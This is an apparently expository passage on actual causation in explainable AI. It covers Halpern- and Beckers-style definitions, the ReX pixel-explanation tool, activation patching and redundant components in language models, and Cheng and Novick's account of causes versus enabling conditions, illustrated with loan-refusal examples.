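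Beckers places actual causes between sufficient explanations and counterfactual explanations. He counts X = x rather than x′ as an actual cause if x belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation and replacing x with x′ would not give an explanation at least as good. Suppose a loan applicant earns $250,000 and has $125,000 in savings, including her $50,000 deposit. She would have got the loan on any salary, so no counterfactual explanation mentions her salary. Earning $250,000 rather than $200,000 is still an actual cause, because a $250,000 salary guarantees approval even without savings and a $200,000 salary does not. She may want to know this before she changes jobs and spends her savings.

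The definition also exposes unfairness that simpler tests miss. Suppose two managers can each veto a job applicant. Billy rejects religious people, and Cindy rejects people who are not religious. Nobody gets hired, so a test that only checks whether changing an applicant's religion changes the result would pass the process as fair. Under Beckers's definition, a religious applicant's religion caused her rejection through Billy. Halpern's definition gives the same result, because she would get the job if her religion were changed while Cindy's decision not to reject her was held fixed.

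The two definitions also agree about Ben, under both the original program and the version that checks for default first. Beckers proves that many of these distinctions vanish when no input affects another. Weak and direct sufficiency are then the same, and an actual cause is a part of some minimal sufficient explanation. He regards this as a warning, since features of people's lives are rarely independent. But when a classifier's inputs are independent, a program can look for minimal sufficient sets without testing for causation separately.

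### Treating an image classifier as a causal model

Chockler and Halpern apply the theory to image classifiers. Their model has one variable for each pixel and one for the output label. They prove that any minimal set of pixel values that guarantees the label also meets the causal requirement in Halpern's definition of explanation, if four assumptions hold:

- no pixel affects another;
- every combination of pixel values can occur;
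- the label depends directly on nothing but the pixels;
- some change to the pixels would change the label.

For partial explanations, they prove a weaker result, in which the program must also check that changing the chosen pixels is likely enough to change the label.

An image usually has several explanations. A classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, or from its tail and hind paws. Chockler and Halpern criticise an earlier adaptation of Halpern's definition, by Mothilal and colleagues, for missing this. In their example, three people can vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Under Halpern's definition, each vote cast explains her victory. The adaptation gives only one explanation, all three votes together, because it requires an explanation to contain a complete actual cause in every possible situation, including the one where all three vote for her.

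The first assumption is the most doubtful. Chockler and Halpern imagine two coupled pixels, where switching on the first turns off the second even if the second has power. This example has the same structure as the rock-throwing one, and tools that ignore the link between the pixels cannot represent that structure. Chockler and Halpern suspect that real images contain causal connections between pixels, and they call for methods that account for them.

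Chockler and colleagues take the opposite view in their 2026 paper. They argue that pixels are correlated but not causally connected, because covering part of a photograph does not alter the remaining pixels. This seems right for questions about what the network did with a finished image, since the network receives the pixels as plain numbers, but it would not be right for questions about the camera or the scene. They also exclude models that first translate an image into concepts and claim to learn causal relations among those concepts.

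Explaining why a classifier did *not* find something is harder. Most brain scans show no tumour, so if K contains scans from the general population, almost any single pixel makes "no tumour" very likely and counts as a good partial explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest restricting K to patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely sites. If doctors know the smallest possible size of a tumour, the explanation could instead be a set of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

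### Searching for the pixels that suffice

Chockler and colleagues built a tool called ReX that looks for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label when a fixed value covers the rest of the image. ReX only needs to run the classifier, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and covered rectangles, and note which combinations keep the label.
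3. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that contains it. If the two left-hand rectangles are jointly sufficient and neither is enough alone, each scores 1/2.
4. Divide the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat, keeping the others they depend on visible. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all score the same.
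5. Do all this for 20 random starting divisions and average the scores.
6. Starting from a fully covered image, uncover pixels in order of their score until the label returns.

The pixels ReX selects are always sufficient for the label, but a few may be unnecessary. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, a region around the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre was enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear one. ReX produced four separate explanations for a photograph of a starfish.

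ReX approximates because exact explanations take too much computation. Checking that a set of pixels is sufficient takes one run of the classifier, but checking that it is minimal may require ruling out a huge number of smaller sets. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete. A wrong answer can be refuted quickly by showing a smaller sufficient set, but no known method quickly confirms every right answer. ReX therefore computes nearly minimal sets, and the number of runs it needs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels.

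The table compares ReX with four tools that score pixels by importance, using three image networks and ImageNet photographs. Each figure is the average share of the image that a program had to uncover, in the tool's order of importance, before the label returned.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
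| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including the last step. Grad-CAM took about 4, but it needs access to the inside of the network. The comparison favours ReX somewhat, because ReX searches for small sufficient sets while the other tools are designed to produce heat maps. Results were mixed on a different measure, the share of the explanation that falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object. ReX scored 64 per cent on one set of photographs with ResNet50, against 33 or less for the other tools, but Grad-CAM and LIME scored slightly higher than ReX on another set.

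### How much do the sufficient pixels explain?

A set of pixels that restores a classifier's label may explain little of its confidence in that label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of an image that ResNet50 classified as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. ReX found a tiny sufficient set, but on those pixels alone the network's confidence was only 0.04. The set counted as sufficient because the test required only that "washbasin" remain the network's top label.

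A set of pixels that suffices for a label against a blank background may also not suffice against other backgrounds. In another example, a small part of a photograph was enough for "ladybug", but uncovering a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label was "ladybug" again. An abductive explanation, as logicians define it, must fix the output whatever values the other features take. Kelly and Chockler prove that the two kinds of explanation coincide if one tests the causal explanation against every possible background, a much larger task than testing it against one.

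They therefore defined two stricter kinds of explanation. A *complete* explanation is a set of pixels that is both sufficient for the label (those pixels alone produce it) and necessary (covering only those pixels changes it). A *1-complete* explanation must also reproduce the network's original confidence. They adapted ReX to approximate both kinds and tested it with three networks on three collections of photographs.

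On average, about 4 per cent of an image was enough to produce the label, but a 1-complete explanation needed about 53 per cent. The washbasin needed 82 per cent. Judging by these figures, the small patches that ReX displays are enough to trigger a label, but much of the remaining image still affects the network's confidence in it. The calculations took about 6 seconds per image for two of the networks and 16 for the third.

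Covering up a complete explanation can also reveal what the network was using the pixels for. When Kelly and Chockler did this to a picture of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 classified it as a guenon, another kind of monkey. The network had apparently used the covered pixels, mainly around the muzzle, to distinguish the two.

### Testing the tools against exact answers

Nobody knows the true list of causes for a photograph's classification, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found them. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* tests tools on logical formulas, where their answers can be checked against the exact degree of responsibility. It includes a fast way to calculate this degree for any formula in which each variable appears only once.

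Ben's rule qualifies if we write it as A ∧ (F ∨ (I ∧ D)). The calculation takes two passes:

1. Work upwards and find the fewest features that one must change to reverse each part of the formula. For I ∧ D the answer is 1. For F ∨ (I ∧ D) it is 2, because both sides are true. For the whole formula it is 1, since changing A is enough.
2. Work downwards and count how many other features must change before the result depends on each one. The count is 0 for A. It is 1 for F, since one must also break I ∧ D, and 1 for I and D, since one must also remove F. Responsibility is 1/(1 + count).

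This gives 1 for A and 1/2 for the others, as before. The running time grows linearly with the length of the formula. No such shortcut works in general for formulas that repeat a variable, so the researchers worked through every row of the truth table for those.

They generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables, trained a neural network to compute each one perfectly, and applied several explanation tools. One was B-ReX, a version of ReX for tables of features. They measured how far each tool's scores were from the exact ones with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. These are the averages for formulas with 10 variables:

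| Tool | Formulas with "and" and "or" only | Formulas that also use "not" and "either but not both" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX came closest in both columns, but it had an advantage because it is designed to estimate responsibility. Shapley values measure a feature's average contribution to the output, so their poor result mainly shows that they are no substitute for responsibility. A good score also doesn't guarantee a helpful explanation, since a tool that matched the standard perfectly would still put Ben's completed form at the top of his list.

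### When the inputs affect one another

The methods described so far assume that changing one input does not change the others. Without that assumption, witnesses matter and the search becomes much larger. Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or follow its equation. A model with n variables therefore has up to 3ⁿ combinations to consider, which is about 23 trillion for 28 variables.

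According to *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026), checking a single candidate under Halpern's simplified definition is D₁ᴾ-complete. The check combines two hard tasks: finding a change and a witness that prevent the outcome, and proving that no smaller change would suffice. Halpern and Pearl's original definition is harder still (Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general), which is one reason recent work prefers the simplified one.

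Strobel and colleagues make the search manageable for yes/no features by checking many combinations at once. Their algorithm picks a candidate cause and leaves open which other variables stay fixed. It calculates the lowest and highest scores the network could give under any of those choices. If the whole range lies above the bank's risk limit, the candidate has no witness and the algorithm drops it. If the whole range lies below the limit, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm takes one more variable and repeats the calculation twice, once with that variable fixed and once without.

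For the applicant their example bank classed as high risk, the algorithm found two causes, high expenses and negative cashflow. The second cause needs the absence of unsecured debt as a witness because, under the causal model, correcting this applicant's cashflow would have created unsecured debt and kept the score high. Income was not a cause, even though a lower income would have reduced expenses.

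The algorithm returns every minimal cause. It finished all test runs on models with up to 28 variables within the 180-second limit, with a median time of 34.5 seconds at 28 variables. Trying every combination took a median of 92 seconds with 20 variables, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new algorithm, and exceeded the time limit with 22. The size of the neural network made little difference. When Strobel and colleagues ignored the links between features in one experiment, the search recovered only a third of the true minimal causes.

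Woydt and colleagues instead work backwards from the results in which the outcome does not occur, using the equations to find every combination of values that could lead to them. To check a candidate cause, they then look for a suitable combination on this list rather than trying alternative values one by one. The method finds all actual causes and is not restricted to yes/no variables, but it is practical only for models with up to about 15 variables.

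Halpern's definition requires only that at least one witness exists, so exact methods may have to search through them all. To handle more variables, Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample possible causes and witnesses at random and average the results, which gives each factor a graded score. In their tests, exact search timed out at 17 variables. Sampling could handle up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables within an hour, and with 89 variables it identified causes correctly 85 per cent of the time. The analyst must choose how likely each witness is to be sampled, and the method may miss a cause that only one rare witness reveals.

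## Why do tests that change one thing at a time miss causes inside neural networks?

Researchers looking for causes inside a network mostly use a version of the but-for test, changing one component at a time. When there were two grounds for refusing Ben, each sufficient on its own, this test found neither. It fails in the same way when the redundant causes are neurons instead of entries on a form.

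### How activation patching works

A language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and words with higher logits are more likely. After "The manager", a good model scores "is" above "are". After "The managers", it does the opposite. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses this pair to explain activation patching, which replaces an internal value of a network with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. To find the components that carry the information that the subject is singular, a researcher takes these steps:

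1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the internal values, called activations.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how far the logit for "is" exceeds the logit for "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value from the plural sentence. Let everything after that component recompute.
4. Record the gap between the logits again and compare it with the gap in step 2.
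5. Repeat for the other components.

For example, if the gap is 4 in step 2 and 1 in step 4, the component's effect on the output, called its indirect effect, is a drop of 3.

The result concerns only the difference between the two sentences. Both are in English and need a verb next, so a component that represents only those facts has the same value in both runs, and swapping that value changes nothing. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this precision an advantage over ablation, which overwrites a component with zero or an average value and can disturb everything the component does.

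Researchers repeat such tests to assemble a circuit, the part of the network they hold responsible for a behaviour. Mueller argues that these circuits leave out causes because a component can affect the next one in a chain without affecting the output, and because redundant components can mask each other's effects.

### Dependence does not pass along chains

Mueller illustrates the first problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. As a causal model:

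- Boulder rolls = 1
- Hiker ducks = Boulder rolls
- Hiker survives = Boulder does not roll, or Hiker ducks

If the boulder falls and the hiker doesn't duck, the hiker dies, so survival depends on the ducking. The ducking depends on the boulder. But if the boulder doesn't fall, the hiker survives without ducking, so survival does not depend on the boulder.

One neuron may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, yet changing the first may leave the output almost the same because its other effects cancel the effect through the second. Mueller cites conditions from Halpern that rule this out. Dependence passes from A through B to C if every route from A to C goes through B and A can bring about every value that B can take. Single neurons rarely meet these conditions, because many neurons influence B and many routes avoid it. The full set of values that one layer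 passes to the next does form a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as one cause.

A case study of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, shows how researchers can miss causes. Marks and colleagues had mapped a circuit that predicts "4" after text containing items numbered 1, 2 and 3. The circuit included a layer 3 feature (a pattern of activity) that promotes the next item in a sequence. But it included no inputs to this feature, because the search kept only components that affected the final prediction.

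Mueller ran the same search again, this time looking for whatever affected the layer 3 feature. The new circuit contained a chain of features:

- Layer 0 features detect particular numbers.
- Layer 1 features detect lists of numbers in any order.
- Layer 2 features detect increasing sequences.

A parallel chain started with all commas and narrowed to commas in lists of numbers. The search also found features that respond to numbered citations, which probably matter little for counting. Keeping every local link would therefore make a circuit unreadable. Mueller recommends keeping some of these links and using varied text to filter out features that matter only for a few inputs. The study covers one feature in one small model, and Mueller labelled the features by hand, so it is an example of the problem and doesn't show how common it is.

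### Redundant components hide one another

Mueller's second problem is the one that Ben's case raised. Suppose neurons A₁ and A₂ both increase the activation of B, which levels off near 1:

B = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6(A₁ + A₂)))

| Active neurons | B |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 |
| Only one | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either neuron alone lowers B by about 0.05, while removing both lowers it by about 0.95. A researcher who tests them one at a time and keeps only components with an effect above 0.1 would discard both.

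Effects in a neural network come in degrees, so changing a partial cause on its own should still have a small effect. But Mueller points out that researchers usually apply a cut-off and treat effects below it as no effect, so they can still miss partial causes. Any search of a large network will miss something, but if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will systematically overlook the more redundant kinds.

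Both neurons are active in this example, so it is a case of overdetermination. In preemption, a backup component contributes only when the first one fails. Preemption is easier to investigate because a researcher can remove a component she has already found and see which others become important. With overdetermination, she may not have found a first component to remove.

### Backup heads and self-repair

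The first clear evidence of preemption in a language model came from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time, and the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

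GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they removed all three by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people, the gap between the logits fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues listed the eight with the largest effect as backups.

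One suspected cause of this self-repair was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed the output of one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer.

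The later layers compensated in two ways. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and some MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately and normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so a layer that contributed 10 points to the answer's logit would appear to contribute about 3.

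Only the first response is preemption. In the second, the MLP layers were already active and suppressed the answer less because there was less to suppress. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance in the changes, but almost all of the compensation at that layer was reduced suppression. The 70 per cent figure therefore overstates the role of backups.

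Mueller writes that removing components one at a time would find the one that acted and miss only its backup. This is true only because the backups are imperfect. If a backup were perfect, removing the original component would leave the output unchanged, so the test would miss that component too.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original layer or the backup is responsible for the output, and suggest that Halpern's theory of actual causation could help. His definition lets us hold the backup at its actual, inactive value while removing the original layer. The answer's logit then falls, so the original layer is a cause and the backup is not. Their measure of a layer's "direct effect" already works this way, since it holds all other components at their values from the ordinary run. This measure misses any component that affects the output only through other components.

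### Adding corruption and restoring clean values

Patching can go in either direction between a clean run, which uses the original sentence, and a corrupted run, which uses the altered one. Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run, as in the "manager" example, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

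Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit of three components to show that the two tests can give opposite results. Components A and B feed into C, which affects the output. All three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Test | If C = A and B | If C = A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | C becomes 0, so the test finds A | C stays 1, so the test misses A |
| Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | C stays 0, so the test misses A | C becomes 1, so the test finds A |

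Noising tests whether a component is necessary when everything else is clean, which is true of both inputs to an AND gate. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient when everything else is corrupted, which is true of either input to an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates. Noising underrates these heads because when one is corrupted, another can still produce the output.

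Testing in both directions would still miss some of the causes of Ben's refusal. Suppose the clean run is his application and the corrupted run is a complete application with no bad marks. This choice already treats the completed form as background. Noising the default, the low income or the high debt alone leaves the refusal in place. Denoising the default brings the refusal back, but denoising income or debt alone does not, because the model needs both. Single changes in either direction miss income and debt because the two form an AND gate inside an OR gate.

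### Recovering the gates in a language model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine noising and denoising to sort the connections in a circuit. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising does, and to an additive gate, where each input contributes its own amount, if both do.

They first checked this on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences about Mary and John. They removed one or two connections into the same component, repeated this 30 times for each component, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. The results matched what was expected from the definitions. In AND gates, removing one connection shifted the predictions about as much as removing two. In OR gates, removing one shifted them little. In additive gates, removing two shifted them much more than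 removing one.

Chen and colleagues then added denoising to three existing search methods and tested them on two further tasks. In one, the model had to complete a range of years with a later year. In the other, it had to match a pronoun to its subject, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". At equal circuit sizes, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged the model's performance more than removing one found with noising alone. This suggests the combined search found more of the redundant parts.

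The combined circuits also varied less between searches. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For the Mary and John task at 5,000 connections, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 127 connections for one method and about 510 for another. With noising alone, which branch of an OR gate the search kept had depended partly on chance.

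When the rest of the network was corrupted, the combined circuits performed the tasks no better than circuits found with noising alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the combined circuits' practical advantage hard to demonstrate. The result is unsurprising, since one branch of an OR gate is enough to do the task. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour very well and still omit redundant causes.

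The sorting depends on both searches being equally strict. If noising keeps too many connections, some additive connections look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore make both searches keep about the same number of connections, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee the right labels. Their theoretical analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, so it doesn't cover a gate inside another gate, as in Ben's case.

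### Is there now evidence of simultaneous overdetermination?

In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model where several active components were each enough to produce the same effect. Mueller expected parallel causes to usually add up, so that each had a visible effect. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this expectation, since additive gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates.

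To demonstrate overdetermination, researchers would have to show that each component is enough without the other, and that removing one does not change the other's contribution. If the other's contribution rises, it was a backup. The OR gates in GPT-2 small are the closest evidence from an ordinary language model. Most of them join components with the same function, but the removal test cannot show whether both were contributing or one was a backup. Wang and colleagues' backup heads are similarly ambiguous, because four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the removal.

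Members of the same group later applied these gates to two larger models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, in Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026). They studied how circuits change during further training, not whether redundant components act at the same time. Circuits moved substantially even for tasks the model had already mastered, so a list of causes may become outdated when a developer updates the model.

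*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives stronger evidence that components act together, but the evidence comes from a language model with logic-like units built in. Removing a single unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount, even though the feature it carried did affect the predictions. Many active units carried the same feature, and removing units together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

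Other components show the opposite pattern. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined ten components that lead Qwen and Llama models to overstate their confidence. Removing all ten had a larger effect than removing any one, but a much smaller effect than the sum of the ten separate effects. If the components were redundant, removing them all would have had a larger effect than that sum. The smaller effect makes sense if the components lie along one chain, where removing any one already disrupts much of what the chain does.

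*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, though it equates overdetermination with redundancy in general. Such redundancy is well established, but the evidence that several sufficient causes operate at the same time in large, ordinary language models is still only suggestive.

### One behaviour, many circuits

If a network contains redundant parts, several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these circuits in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "either but not both" for two inputs. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and could interpret each one as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on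 average.

When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, so a model that performs many tasks may have fewer rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

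In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, which might suggest that the models used a different mechanism for rare words.

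Further tests gave no reliable evidence that the models used separate mechanisms for different groups of words. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. Redundancy probably explains why the circuits found in Pythia differed. When two connections are interchangeable, a search that removes connections one by one can remove either but must then keep the other, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

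Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including connections the search did not select. This can hide causes that the search missed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having many explanations may not matter if each one lets people predict or control the model. That is a good reply for an engineer who only needs to change the behaviour, but less satisfactory for someone asking what caused a particular output. Two redundant circuits can both be causes, so an answer that leaves one out is incomplete. And if two accounts of the steps a single circuit carries out are incompatible, at least one is wrong.

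### What a patching result assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind claims based on activation patching:

- The tested components include every causal route to the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a parallel route that was dormant in the ordinary run.
- The chosen measure, such as a difference between logits, captures the behaviour of interest.

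Removing one component may bring another into use, and this self-repair can violate the second assumption. Lin and Liu also describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the apparently correct direction of activity changed the model's behaviour as expected. Activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, had the same effect, so the result did not show which direction the model normally used.

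Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten interpretability papers. None had a section devoted to them, although six discussed them in part. In a second audit, two people assessed another 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details. The first sample was small and hand-picked, and neither audit shows how often the assumptions are false.

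*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar limit. If removing a circuit changes a model's behaviour on certain prompts, researchers may conclude that the removal has that effect on those prompts, but not that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports wider calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

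### The cost of testing sets of components

Mueller does not think these problems refute counterfactual methods, and rejects a return to regularity theories, arguing that they confuse correlation with causation. Researchers can still change several components at once. In the example with neurons A₁ and A₂, removing both reveals their importance. Halpern's definition already allows for this, since a cause may consist of several variables.

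Testing components in sets is difficult because there are so many combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in total, and neurons are smaller units than heads, so they form even more. Combining noising and denoising takes only about twice as much computation as using one of them, but as Ben's case shows, it does not replace testing sets.

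Wang and colleagues' full circuit for the Mary and John task had 26 heads, including the backups. To check whether it was complete, they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared how well each still performed. A large gap would mean that the model contained useful parts that the circuit lacked. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so researchers test only a selection, and which sets they choose can change the conclusion.

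Randomly chosen sets of heads produced only small gaps, as did sets of heads with the same function, so the circuit appeared complete. The researchers then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible. They found a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original margin between the two names, which showed that the circuit was missing important components. The sets that produced large gaps mixed heads with different functions, so the researchers would have been unlikely to guess them.

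More recent methods also avoid testing every combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's parameters into small parts and checks which ones are necessary for a given output. It partly or wholly removes random combinations of the supposedly unnecessary parts, and also searches for the combinations whose removal damages the output most. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores sets of attention heads by patching all the heads in a set at once, in both directions, so interactions between heads affect the score.

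*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* removes a feature in one operation from all the units that carry it. This takes less computation than searching through sets of units, but the researcher must already know which feature to remove.

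## Why is it hard to separate triggering causes from enabling conditions?

An investigator who has found every cause of a decision, including the redundant ones, still has to determine which of them triggered it. Accident investigators blame a plane crash on a failed component and do not mention gravity, although the crash needed both. Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, point out that the failure and gravity have the same logical relation to the crash. Each was necessary, and together with the other necessary factors they guaranteed it.

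Ana's refusal has this structure. Because she has no default, the lender's rule reduces in her case to R = A ∧ I ∧ D, so the model refuses if the application is complete and shows low income and high debt. Swapping any two of A, I and D leaves the rule unchanged, so no test based only on this rule can distinguish the role of her completed form from that of her high debt, as a loan officer would.

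Events typically need a whole set of conditions, and in 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that he thought people's choice of one of them as "the cause" was capricious. If he was right, a lender that tells Ana it refused her because she completed the form is as accurate as one that mentions her debt.

### Abnormal conditions and deliberate acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré replied in 1959 that the choice is systematic. They argued that people pick out as the cause either a departure from the normal course of things or a free and deliberate human act. Oxygen is normally present, so people blame a fire on the dropped cigarette. But if a fire broke out in part of a factory process where special care is taken to exclude oxygen, it would be natural to say that oxygen caused it. On this view, the choice depends on context because different things are normal in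 different contexts.

The first criterion gives a sensible answer for Ana if most applications are complete and most applicants have neither a low income nor high debt. The second is less helpful because, on its own, it would favour the fact that she filled in the form. That was the most clearly deliberate act among the facts that led to her refusal, but it is the one factor a loan officer would leave out.

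Cheng and Novick object that abnormality alone cannot distinguish causes, enabling conditions and irrelevant factors. If a man's flat explodes while he is wearing his wedding ring, the ring and the oxygen in the room are both normal, but only the oxygen is relevant to the explosion, so a separate test is needed to rule out the ring. Causes can also be common. A virus causes a disease however widespread it is, and sunlight causes skin cancer although nearly everyone is exposed to it.

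"Normal" can also mean "proper" instead of "usual", but then the same factor can be a cause or an enabling condition depending on whether its effect is desirable. If only undesirable things had causes, sunlight would cause the dandelions in a garden to grow but only enable the daffodils to grow.

### Which cases are being compared?

Cheng and Novick propose that people compare a limited set of cases, which they call the focal set. They adapted the idea partly from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's notion of a causal field. Someone who asks why a forest caught fire wants to know how this occasion differed from other days in the same forest, and all of those days had oxygen. Within the focal set, people judge a factor by its contrast:

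contrast = (share of cases with the factor in which the effect occurs) − (share of cases without the factor in which it occurs).

A factor is a cause if it has a noticeable contrast and is a plausible candidate. A factor present in every case in the focal set has no contrast there, because there are no cases without it. It counts as an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other set of cases, and as irrelevant if it never does. Oxygen is an enabling condition for the forest fire, and stones on the forest floor are irrelevant.

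The table applies this to the lender's rule, with every combination of features equally common.

| Cases compared | A (complete) | F (default) | I (low income) | D (high debt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 applications | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The 8 complete applications | constant | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The 4 complete applications without a default | constant | constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
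| The 4 complete applications with a default | constant | constant | 0 | 0 |

Among complete applications, all applicants with a default are refused, as are a quarter of those without one, so F has a contrast of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Low income and high debt each raise the share of refusals from one half to three quarters, a contrast of 0.25. Cheng and Novick also define a contrast for two factors together, which measures how much more difference one makes when the other is present. For low income and high debt this is (1 − 0.5) − (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the pair matters more than either factor alone.

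The choice of focal set largely determines which factors count as triggering causes and which as enabling conditions. The completed form has the largest contrast if the set includes incomplete applications, but if the set contains only complete ones, the form becomes an enabling condition, as a loan officer would expect. The third row is the natural choice for Ana, and it gives her income and debt equal weight.

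Ben's case is harder to classify. He has two grounds for refusal, and if the focal set is narrowed to people who share one of them, the other has a contrast of zero. This brings back the problem of overdetermination. The contrast describes what tends to happen in a group, so it may not show what caused one person's refusal.

### What people call a cause

Cheng and Novick tested their proposal against the view that an enabling condition is something the listener already knows. In their first experiment, 76 students read about Joan, whose garden flourishes while some of her neighbours' plants are brown and shrivelled. Half of the students read that Joan's mother asked her why, and the other half read that an alien who knew very little about plants asked her. The students answered in Joan's place, then classified several factors as causes, mere conditions or neither.

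The students mentioned both factors more often to the alien, with 66 per cent mentioning watering and 26 per cent sunlight, than to the mother, with 32 and 5 per cent. But the listener hardly affected which factors they called causes. Watering differed between the gardens, and 90 per cent called it a cause with either listener. Sunlight was the same in all the gardens, and only 18 per cent called it a cause with the alien and 21 per cent with the mother, although every student knew that plants need it.

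This result bears on Halpern's definition, under which an explanation omits background conditions because the listener already knows them. Knowing about a condition seems to affect whether people mention it but not whether they regard it as the cause, so a program that merely leaves out known facts would imitate only part of what people do.

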